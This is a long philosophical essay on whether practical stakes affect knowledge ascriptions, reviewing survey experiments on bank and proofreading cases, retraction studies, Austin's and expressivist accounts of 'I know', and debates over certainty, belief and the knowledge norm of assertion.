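In *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, Pinillos suggests that philosophers infer more from the bank cases than other people do. When philosophers read that Bob has a lot to lose, they immediately infer that he shouldn't assume the bank will be open. Pinillos therefore added a statement to each version of Rose and colleagues' story. Participants read in the low-stakes version that, given Bob's evidence, it is appropriate for him and his wife to assume in their reasoning that the bank will be open, and in the high-stakes version that it isn't. Pinillos reports that this produced a large difference in how often people said that Bob knew.

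This is some evidence that ordinary people accept a connection like the knowledge-action principle but don't always notice for themselves when the stakes make it unwise to rely on a claim. It is weaker evidence that stakes affect knowledge, because the added statement mentions Bob's evidence, and participants may take this as a hint that the evidence in the high-stakes version is poor.

### How much evidence is enough

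Pinillos had found an effect of stakes in 2012 by asking a different question. Participants read about Peter, who has written a paper for an English class. Typos in it would matter either very little or a great deal. Participants said how many times Peter has to proofread the paper before he knows it has none. Rose and colleagues report that the median answer was 2 at low stakes and 5 at high stakes.

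Buckwalter and Schaffer replaced "knows" in this question, asking how often Peter has to proofread before he "believes", "guesses" or "hopes" that there are no typos. People still gave larger numbers when the stakes were high. Hoping that a paper is free of typos doesn't take any proofreading, so they concluded that the stakes were affecting how people understood "has to". Peter ought to check more when he has more to lose, whatever he knows.

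Francis and colleagues gave their six stories to another 109 people, who said how much checking or thinking each character needed to do before knowing. The amount generally rose with the stakes, but in the vaccine story it levelled off once a mistake would kill 15 people, and in a story about a homeowner's possessions only the highest stakes made a clear difference.

Some participants answered a negative version of the question instead, such as how many times Elaine can consult her checklist and still not know that she is making the vaccine correctly. Stakes affected these answers in five of the six stories. "Can" doesn't express what Elaine ought to do, so Buckwalter and Schaffer's explanation doesn't easily apply. But this reply doesn't explain why the effect appears with "hopes", which is part of their evidence. Asking the negative question with the other verbs too would be a better test.

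The negative question also drew many more answers of "never", meaning that no amount of checking would be enough. These made up 22 per cent of the answers to the negative question, compared with 2 per cent for the positive one. The difference is unexpected because the two versions should reveal the same threshold. If Elaine needs three checks to know, she can make at most two without knowing. Francis and colleagues suggest that the negative wording makes people think of ways Elaine could check repeatedly and still be mistaken. If a change of wording can lead so many more people to answer "never", their answers may not reflect a settled view of how much evidence knowledge requires.

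Mikkel Gerken offers another explanation for the effect, that participants instead answer the easier question of how much evidence a person should have before acting. This fits the positive question well, but Francis and colleagues argue that it fits the negative one badly, because asking how much someone can check without knowing doesn't suggest a question about when to act.

On Nagel's account, people with more to lose take longer to make up their minds, so the effect of stakes should shrink if the character has already done so. Pinillos told participants that the character had formed the belief and still found an effect. Two researchers from the graded-stakes work later tested 187 people with stories in which each character is "completely confident". Answers to the positive question were still higher at high stakes, by an average of about 1.8 checks (minutes of thought in one story; 95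 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.5).

Participants in that experiment also rated their own confidence. It was slightly lower at high stakes for the positive question, but this difference did not explain why they demanded more evidence. One weakness of the test is that participants rated their confidence in the number they had just given, whereas the rival explanation concerns their confidence that the character is right.

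### Why the two designs disagree

Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both designs in 17 populations across 11 countries, in 14 languages, including indigenous populations and others that earlier researchers had not tested. They found no sign that stakes mattered when the evidence was fixed, but did find an effect when people said how much evidence was needed. So the disagreement between the designs is not limited to the English-speaking internet users who take most such surveys.

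Porter and colleagues think that people's beliefs about when to call something knowledge conflict with how they judge particular cases. This is possible, since people can also sincerely believe in a grammar rule that they break every day. A participant might say that someone with a lot to lose should check five times before they count as knowing, and still say that Bob knows because of one earlier visit.

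If this reading is right, the evidence-seeking results do little to support contextualism, which is a theory of how people use "know", not of what they believe about its use. But there is a conflict only if the evidence-seeking question measures beliefs about knowledge. If Gerken or Buckwalter and Schaffer are right, participants are saying how careful a person should be, and they can consistently add that Bob knows but ought to check.

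### Standing by a claim

*Much at stake in knowledge* (Dinges and Zakkou, 2021) introduced the retraction design, which tests how people use the word "know" rather than what they think it requires. Participants imagine driving home with a colleague, Peter. They remember that the bank was open on a Saturday three weeks ago, and tell him, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow." Then their partner phones. In the neutral version, the call is about watering the plants and making dinner. In the stakes version, the partner says that a very important bill is due and the money must be in the account by Saturday. In the third version, the partner has seen a sign saying that another branch no longer opens on Saturdays. Peter then asks whether they stand by their claim to know.

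Shurakov repeated the experiment with 100 participants for each version, and tested another 300 on claims about someone else. In that variant, Peter remembers the Saturday visit, and the participant says that Peter knows. The partner's call raises the stakes for the participant but not for Peter.

| Percentage who did not stand by the claim | Neutral call | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
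| Dinges and Zakkou: bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Dinges and Zakkou: proofreading | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov: "I know" | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov: "Peter knows" | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov: "I know", sceptics removed | 6% | 43% | 95% |

These effects are far larger than researchers have usually found with fixed evidence. On the measure that gave 0.051 for Bob's claim, the difference between 7 and 53 per cent is about 0.5, or ten times as large. Even so, about half the participants stood by their claim when the stakes rose.

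Shurakov's second experiment, in the last row, addressed a possible flaw in the first. Some participants may never have accepted that a visit three weeks earlier was enough for knowledge, and used the higher stakes as a reason to withdraw a claim the researcher had assigned to them. Shurakov let participants choose between "I know" and "I don't know" before the phone call. Of 450 people, 53 chose "I don't know" and took no further part. At higher stakes, 43% retracted, compared with 53% in the first experiment. This difference was not statistically significant, and the effect of stakes remained large.

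### Which theories the retractions favour

Shurakov considers the results a serious challenge to classical invariantism, which holds that the standard for knowledge is the same whatever the stakes. On that view, a call about an unpaid bill should cause no more retractions than a call about watering the plants.

But a classical invariantist can question what the retractions mean. "Do you stand by that?" can be a request for a guarantee, and a person may refuse to give one without thinking that what they said was false. Shurakov concedes that not standing by a claim differs from taking it back. If people would also decline to stand by "The bank will be open tomorrow", the effect would not be specific to knowledge. The stakes version also draws attention to a way of being wrong, by mentioning that it would be a disaster to find the bank closed. Dinges and Zakkou concluded from a further experiment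 that thinking of more possible errors explained only part of the effect.

Another explanation is that stakes distort people's estimates of how good the evidence is. Harris and colleagues showed people a two-coloured picture of the ground under a training area for military pilots, and asked how likely it was that falling debris would land on the white part. People gave higher estimates if the white part represented a crowded town than if it represented wasteland, although the picture was the same. Underestimating the risk to a town could lead to deaths, so they leaned towards overestimating it. Participants who learn about the unpaid bill may likewise underestimate how likely the bank is to be open, and so conclude, by the same standard as before, that they don't know. This would explain the retractions without any change in what knowledge requires, but it implies that many of the people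 who retracted were mistaken.

Interest-relativists can easily explain why people withdraw "I know", since the speaker's interests have changed. The claims about Peter are harder for them to explain, because his stakes stay the same. On their view he should still know, yet 61 per cent of participants withdrew the claim that he did. An interest-relativist can reply that people project their own worries onto Peter, but must then explain why most readers of Bob's story still say that he knows, even when told that Bob has a lot to lose.

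Contextualists predict the result about Peter, because on their view the speaker's situation sets the standard. Grindrod, Andow and Hansen had also found some support for contextualism in 2019, with the evidence held fixed and using claims about other people. But MacFarlane objected that contextualists should expect people to defend their earlier claims. DeRose answers that someone now in a high-stakes conversation applies the strict standard for "know" even when talking about earlier knowledge, and so can't properly say "I knew, but now I don't."

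The results also fit relativism, which MacFarlane defends. On this view, whether a claim to know is true depends on the standards of the person assessing it, not the speaker's. Someone who learns about the bill can therefore judge their earlier claim false, and has a reason to take it back. Shurakov accepts that the experiments can't decide between contextualism and relativism, because nobody asked participants whether the original claim had been true.

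Wang (2026) objects more generally that experimenters have not clearly separated knowledge from attributions of knowledge, and so cannot objectively assess DeRose's contextualism. This objection seems stronger when surveys are used against interest-relativism, a theory of knowledge itself. Rose and colleagues grant that their results have little bearing on theories that aren't meant to explain everyday talk. But contextualism is a theory about the word "know", and DeRose appeals to ordinary usage to support it.

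### People with something to lose

Nobody who takes a survey about Bob will miss a payment if the bank is shut. Alexander Jackson argues that this is why surveys with fixed evidence fail to find an effect that exists in everyday life. The explanation has four parts:

1. People need more evidence to treat a matter as settled when more depends on it. Someone may take it for granted that their car will be safe on the street for two hours, but not if there is a million dollars in the glove box.
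2. People sometimes adopt the standard that suits someone else's task, so that they can be of help.
3. They are more likely to do this when the task is *psychologically close*, meaning that it is real, happening soon and nearby, and faced by someone they feel connected to. Otherwise they usually fall back on a general-purpose standard.
4. They judge whether another person knows something by the standard they are using for their own beliefs at the time.

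Bob is an imaginary stranger, so participants judge him by their general-purpose standard no matter how much he has to lose. A friend helping Hannah pay her bill would use a stricter standard, and might deny that a passer-by with the same evidence as Bob knew when the bank was open.

There is good evidence for the first part. In one kind of experiment, people watch dots on a screen, judge whether they are mostly moving left or right, and earn money for each correct answer in a limited time. When a wrong answer brings a few seconds' delay, which leaves them less time to earn money, they look for longer and make fewer mistakes. Students offered extra credit for getting nine out of ten tasks right also demanded more evidence before deciding.

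The evidence for the third part is less direct. In studies that Alison Ledgerwood has reviewed, participants heard a stranger's opinion of a government policy, such as deporting more undocumented immigrants, and then gave their own opinion in private. They moved towards the stranger's view if the policy was due to start the following week, but not if it was due the following year. This suggests that people adapt their evaluations to those around them when an event is close, but it doesn't show that they change their standards for knowledge.

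The retraction results fit this explanation fairly well. Participants imagine that the unpaid bill is their own, which makes the task less remote than Bob's, and they may then judge Peter's evidence by the strict standard they have adopted for themselves. The evidence-seeking results fit less well, since Elaine and her vaccine are as remote as Bob. Jackson explains those results by other factors.

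Jackson's account predicts that stakes will have little effect in stories about strangers, so the many surveys that found no effect don't count against it. They don't support it much either, because classical invariantism predicts the same thing. The experiments with dots and extra credit used real incentives, but they measured how much evidence people wanted before making up their own minds, not whether they would say that someone else knew. Jackson acknowledges that the account still needs testing in situations closer to real life.

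Researchers could, for instance, show participants another person's evidence, pay them for relying on that person only if the person turns out to be right, and ask whether the person knows. They could then vary how much participants lose if they make a mistake. But researchers could ethically put only modest sums at risk, much less than Hannah stands to lose.

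## What people do when they say "I know"

In the retraction experiments, participants said whether they stood by "I know". People also ask whether someone stands by an offer or a promise. This similarity seems natural if, as the expression claim holds, "I know" expresses a decision to rely on something and does not describe a state of mind. Several philosophers have held similar views.

### Giving one's word

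Austin (1946), in *Other Minds*, compared "I know" with "I promise". A person who promises to come to dinner takes on an obligation. The promise doesn't report an especially firm intention, since no intention is firmer than fully intending to come. Similarly, "I know" cannot report a higher degree of confidence than being quite sure, because there is none. Austin wrote, "When I say 'I know', I give others my word". Someone who says "I'm sure the bank is open" leaves others to decide how far to trust them, whereas someone who says "I know" entitles others to rely on it and to tell a third person that they know it too.

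Austin thought people could say "I know" without ruling out every possible mistake. They should not say it if they have a concrete reason to think they may be wrong in this case, but the fact that all humans make mistakes is not such a reason. Similarly, anyone who promises to come to dinner might fall ill, but unless they already feel unwell, that is no reason not to promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, the essay already contains the distinction Austin later developed between describing things and doing things with words.

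In 1956, A. J. Ayer gave a more traditional definition of knowledge. To know something, a person must be sure of it, it must be true, and they must have the right to be sure. The last condition involves an evaluation, because people grant or refuse that right according to some standard.

In 1990, Edward Craig began his account of knowledge by asking what the word "know" is for. People depend on one another for information, so they need a way to identify good informants on a particular question. Different people consult the same informant for different purposes, and some have much more to lose than others if the information is wrong. Craig thought this raises the standard for a good informant above what any one inquirer happens to need.

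Allan Gibbard's proposal is closest to the expression claim. He suggests in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that calling something knowledge is planning to rely on it. If Sarah says that Hannah knows when the bank opens, she is expressing a plan to rely on Hannah's judgment of the opening time. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard describes the general approach as a form of expressivism, which explains words such as "warranted" without defining them in terms of natural facts.

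*Expressivism about Knowledge and the Value of Knowledge* (Kappel, 2010) develops a similar view in more detail, without endorsing it. On this view, to say that Hannah knows the bank is open is to approve of her treating it as true, no longer checking, and acting without allowing for the possibility that it is shut. Kappel uses this to distinguish knowledge from justified belief, since one can call someone's belief true and justified and still think that they should keep checking.

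Not every use of "know" seems to express approval of acting without further inquiry. The nurse in Brown's example said that the surgeon knew which kidney to remove but shouldn't operate without checking. If "she knows" expressed that approval, the nurse would have both approved and condemned operating without checking. Kappel says only that calling something knowledge *normally* involves judging that further inquiry is pointless.

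### "So you didn't know"

A customer who says "I know the bank is open" and then finds it shut may still have made a good decision in going. The customer can keep defending that decision but can't still say "I knew it was open". If "I know" expressed only the decision to go, the customer would have no reason to take it back.

*‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’* (Vaccarino Bremner 2020) discusses Mark Kaplan's version of this objection to Austin. The comparison with promising seems to fail here, because a person who breaks a promise did promise.

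Austin had anticipated the objection and thought the contrast was smaller than it looked. If someone guarantees to protect you and then lets you down, you can say, "You said you guaranteed it, but you didn't." A man who is already married can say all the right words at a second wedding, but the marriage is void. "I know" might be void in the same way when the claim is false.

This reply is fair but incomplete. The customer's "I know" is void because the bank was shut, so Austin needs the rule that nobody can know what isn't true. Whether the customer's claim meets that rule depends on whether the bank was open, not on what the customer did or decided.

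Vaccarino Bremner defends Austin by separating knowing from saying "I know". The customer may have been warranted in saying it, and remains answerable to anyone who relied on it, even though the customer turned out not to know. This seems right about the act of speaking. Vaccarino Bremner thereby also concedes that knowing is something else, since the customer performed the act perfectly well without knowing.

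Kappel answers the objection by restricting the evaluation to true beliefs. "Hannah knows that the bank is open" then applies only to a true belief, and expresses approval of the position from which she holds it. If the bank turns out to be shut, she has no true belief to approve of. But much of what a speaker conveys with "I know" is then descriptive, namely that the bank is open and that the speaker believes it, so the expressivist has only the approval left to explain.

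Lies raise a similar difficulty. Austin said that phrases like "I know" cannot strictly be lies, though they can imply lies. But if a clerk with no idea about the Saturday hours says "I know we're open" to get rid of a customer, most people would call that a lie. An insincere promise is still a promise and binds the person who made it, and the clerk has likewise given an assurance, but the clerk still doesn't know whether they're open on Saturday.

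### "If she knows, she will call"

The other main objection comes from sentences in which nobody vouches for anything. Consider this argument:

1. If Hannah knows that the bank is shut, she will call.
2. Hannah knows that the bank is shut.
3. So she will call.

The argument is plainly valid, so "knows" must mean the same in both premises. But someone can accept the first premise without having any idea whether the bank is shut or deciding to rely on anything. The same is true of someone who asks, "Does Hannah know?" Peter Geach objected to Austin that treating "I know" as a kind of ritual act does not explain how it can serve as a premise under the ordinary rules of logic.

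In a footnote, Austin limited the comparison to "I know" and "I promise" in the first person and the present tense. This leaves the connection between "I know" and "she knows" unexplained. If Hannah says "I know the bank is shut", and Sarah reports that Hannah knows it is shut, they seem to agree about a single fact. Vaccarino Bremner replies to Geach that philosophers would struggle to find such syllogisms in ordinary conversation. That may be true of complete syllogisms, but people do say things like "If she knows, she'll call".

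A better reply draws on promising itself. "If Hannah promises, she will come" doesn't make a promise either, yet nobody concludes that "I promise" only describes. The verb can mean the same thing in every sentence and still have an additional effect when used in the first person. "Know" could likewise always describe the same condition, and saying "I know" could also give the hearer an assurance. This reply keeps Austin's observation about what speakers do but gives up the claim that "I know" is not a description.

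Gibbard's approach is more ambitious because it uses plans to explain what "know" means in every sentence. Accepting a conditional means ruling out a combination. Someone who accepts the first premise rules out planning to rely on Hannah's judgment that the bank is shut while expecting her not to call. If they then form that plan, they must expect her to call. So the argument is valid, and nobody has to form a plan just to accept the conditional.

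This deals with the logic, but it makes the first premise a strange prediction. Whether Hannah calls depends on what she has found out, not on anyone else's plans to rely on her. Gibbard could answer that the facts that lead people to plan to rely on her, such as her having read the notice on the door, also explain why she would call. But then the facts alone explain the call, and a word that simply described them would work just as well. Kappel accepts that a full defence of expressivism needs a reply to Geach's problem, but leaves that reply for other work.

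Craig's idea explains questions better. A person who asks "Who knows whether the bank is open?" is looking for a good informant and cannot yet have decided to rely on either answer. Craig's account is about what the word "know" is for, so the word could still describe something about the informant.

### Knowing without being certain

If "I know" does describe a state of mind, complete confidence is an obvious candidate. Unger's evidence was that sentences such as "I know that it's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sound inconsistent. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, agrees that they sound wrong but denies that knowledge requires certainty.

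The oddness mostly disappears in the third person, as with the cautious friend who knows which party a politician belongs to but is somewhat unsure of it. By contrast, "She knows that it's raining, but it isn't" is as bad as the first-person version. General statements follow the same pattern. "Everything anyone knows is true" sounds trivially correct, while "Everyone is certain of everything she knows" does not. Unger himself described an examiner who asks for the date of the Battle of Hastings, hears a hesitant "1066" and accepts that the student knows it, though Unger put this down to loose talk.

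Stanley points out that "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds just as bad, although it doesn't contain the word "know". He concludes that the oddness comes from asserting something while admitting doubt. He proposes that people should assert only what they are certain of, and that how much confidence counts as certainty depends on the context. Someone can be certain enough to say that a shop is open even if they would refuse to bet on it at some odds. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet defends a similar rule, in which certainty depends on the strength of a person's evidence and not on how sure they feel.

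If Stanley is right, others expect certainty from a speaker who says "I know" only because the speaker is asserting something. The hesitant student, who got the right date from reading but might not stake anything on it, is also a counterexample to the idea that knowing a claim is being confident enough to rely on it.

### Thinking the favourite will win

"Think" and "believe" seem to require much less than "know". Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that everyday belief is compatible with fairly low confidence. It sounds incoherent to say "She'll probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win", but the sentence is fine if "know" replaces "think". "Believe" doesn't seem to be stronger than "think" either, because it is just as strange to say that Tim thinks the dog is outside but doesn't believe she is.

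Even "probably" may be too strong. In an example that Dorst gives, three horses are running, and the betting gives them these chances:

| | Chance of winning | Expected value of believing it will win |
|---|---|---|
| Horse A | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.01 |
| Horse B | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.8 = −0.26 |
| Horse C | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.8 = −0.35 |

Most people asked who they think will win would say horse A, though it is more likely to lose than win. The last column uses the formula for the value of true and false beliefs, with invented values of 1 for a true belief and −0.8 for a false one. These values give a threshold of 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44, so only the belief about A is worth having.

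The probability that A will lose is 0.55, which is also above 0.44. Dorst requires the threshold for a claim's negation to rise as the threshold for the claim falls, so that a person can't believe both that A will win and that A will lose. Here the probability that A will lose would have to be above 1 − 0.44, or about 0.56, so 0.55 is not enough.

People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. Dorst describes a lottery in which Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets and 520 other people have one each. People can naturally say "Steve" when asked "Who do you think will win?", but they will say that he'll lose when asked "Do you think Steve will win or lose?" If Peterson holds all 520 of the other tickets, the natural answer to the first question is Peterson, although Steve's chance is still 0.48.

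If this is what "believe" means, believing something does not require high confidence in it, or even confidence of one half. Belief also differs from reliance, since a person can say "I think A will win" while sensibly declining to rely on it. If A has a 45% chance of winning, they should refuse an even bet of $1 on A, because its expected value is $0.45 − $0.55, or −$0.10.

Philosophers who care about outright belief can reply that they mean something stronger than "think". A punter who thinks that A will win has not settled the question or ruled out B and C. This case fits Easwaran's remark that an attitude which values truth above avoiding error is closer to guessing, since a false belief here does less harm than a true one does good. Roger Clarke argues in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that the stronger attitude is not just a philosopher's invention. One sign that "think" is weak is that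 "I don't think A will win" usually means "I think A won't win", whereas "I don't know that A will win" does not mean "I know A won't". According to Clarke, English has other ordinary expressions for attributing belief that do not behave like "think" in such tests.

This reply preserves outright belief as a real attitude, but defenders of the threshold view can then no longer assume that what people say about who "believes" or "thinks" something is evidence about where a high threshold lies.

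"Think", "certain" and "know" also do not mark three levels on one scale:

| | Can be true if the claim is false? | Can be true if she has real doubts? |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks that A will win | Yes | Yes |
| She is certain that A will win | Yes | No |
| She knows that A will win | No | Yes, if Stanley is right |

### Stating something outright

A speaker can also leave out all three words and just say "Horse A will win". Many philosophers hold that people should assert something only if they know it. This rule is called the knowledge norm of assertion, and Williamson is its best-known defender. It explains why "How do you know?" is a natural response to a plain statement, and why "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* traces it to the idea that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it.

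Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre conclude that assertion requires much more than belief. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, accept that belief is weak but argue that assertion is equally weak. In one of their cases, John is bringing takeaway for dinner. Liam thinks it is 55 per cent likely to be Indian, 25 per cent Chinese, 15 per cent Thai and 5 per cent Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favourite, after all." This seems an ordinary thing to say, though Liam doesn't know that John will bring Indian.

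They also point out that people invite assertions by asking "What do you think?", and that only some questions are natural replies to an assertion. If Liam asserts something, Mark could ask "Are you sure?" or "Do you know that?", but "Do you think that?" would be very odd. If assertion requires belief but not knowledge or certainty, only the last question is redundant.

The strongest evidence for the knowledge norm was the oddness of saying "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." Mandelkern and Dorst challenge this evidence with the example of a game show contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. Asked to guess, she says, "Ok, hm. The war started in 1760." Both remarks are fine, but she still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Since everyone accepts her answer without requiring her to know it, a rule requiring knowledge cannot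 explain why combining the two remarks sounds wrong.

"Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" also sounds wrong, yet nobody thinks speakers must be willing to bet their lives on everything they say. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must *act* as if they were absolutely certain while making an assertion, just as someone giving an order acts as if others will obey. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd for a similar reason. They admit they do not know why such a rule would exist.

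A defender of the knowledge norm can say that the host has suspended it by asking for a guess, and that people making predictions are understood to be guessing too. Experiments also support a strict norm. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* describes the case for the knowledge rule as "beyond reasonable doubt". According to the same paper, studies by Markus Kneer seemed to show that people think speakers should sometimes assert falsehoods, but later studies found a flaw in them, and removing it restored the earlier results. Those results support a rule that requires truth, but they are weaker evidence for one that requires knowledge, because truth is only part of knowledge.

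The game show example shows that a plain statement can be acceptable without knowledge when everyone expects a guess, but this does not extend to "I know". A contestant who is guessing may say "The war started in 1760", but not "I know that the war started in 1760", even though the host has asked for an answer and a wrong one would have the same consequences either way.

### Who pays for the mistake

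A speaker who says "probably" leaves the hearer to decide what to do about the risk. Suppose the passenger who tells Louise and Harry about the unmarked train says, "It's a local nine times out of ten." Louise, whose threshold is 2/3, should board, and Harry, whose threshold is 20/21, should wait. Each can combine the same probability with their own stakes, as Jeffrey wanted the vet and the doctor to do with the vaccine.

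Suppose the passenger says, "I know it's a local", and Harry boards. If the train is an express, Harry misses the start of his daughter's game and the passenger loses nothing. But the passenger is now to blame for Harry's loss, because of the words "I know". Harry can fairly complain, which he could hardly have done if the passenger had said "nine times out of ten". As Austin noted, someone who says "I know" lightly may be responsible for getting other people into trouble.

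The expression claim therefore puts the risk in the wrong place. The passenger may not be taking the train, and so may have no decision to make about relying on the claim. If saying "I know" involves a decision about risk, it is a decision to vouch for something that *other people* may rely on, often without knowing what those people stand to lose.

Craig's account explains why such a word would be useful. Harry should rely on the passenger and board only if people who say "I know" in such circumstances are right more than twenty times in twenty-one. If people said "I know" whenever they were confident enough for their own purposes, it would be useless to anyone with more at stake than the speaker. Blaming people who say it carelessly helps to keep it reliable.

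The speaker's caution may still vary with the occasion. In Austin's example, someone says "I know he's in, because his hat is in the hall." That is good enough at home, but in court the speaker should say only "I believe he's in." Contextualists would say that the court applies a stricter standard for "knowing". But the example also supports a simpler explanation, that people become less willing to give their word when more depends on it. This would account for some of the retractions in the experiments, even if the standard for knowledge stayed the same.

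Knowing something cannot consist in giving one's word for it, because people know many things without vouching for them. A student revising alone may think "I know this one" without assuring anybody. A bank clerk who has seen the Saturday rota may tell a customer only that the bank will "probably" be open, to avoid blame if something goes wrong. If the customer stayed at home because of that "probably" and later heard about the rota, they could fairly complain that the clerk had known all along.
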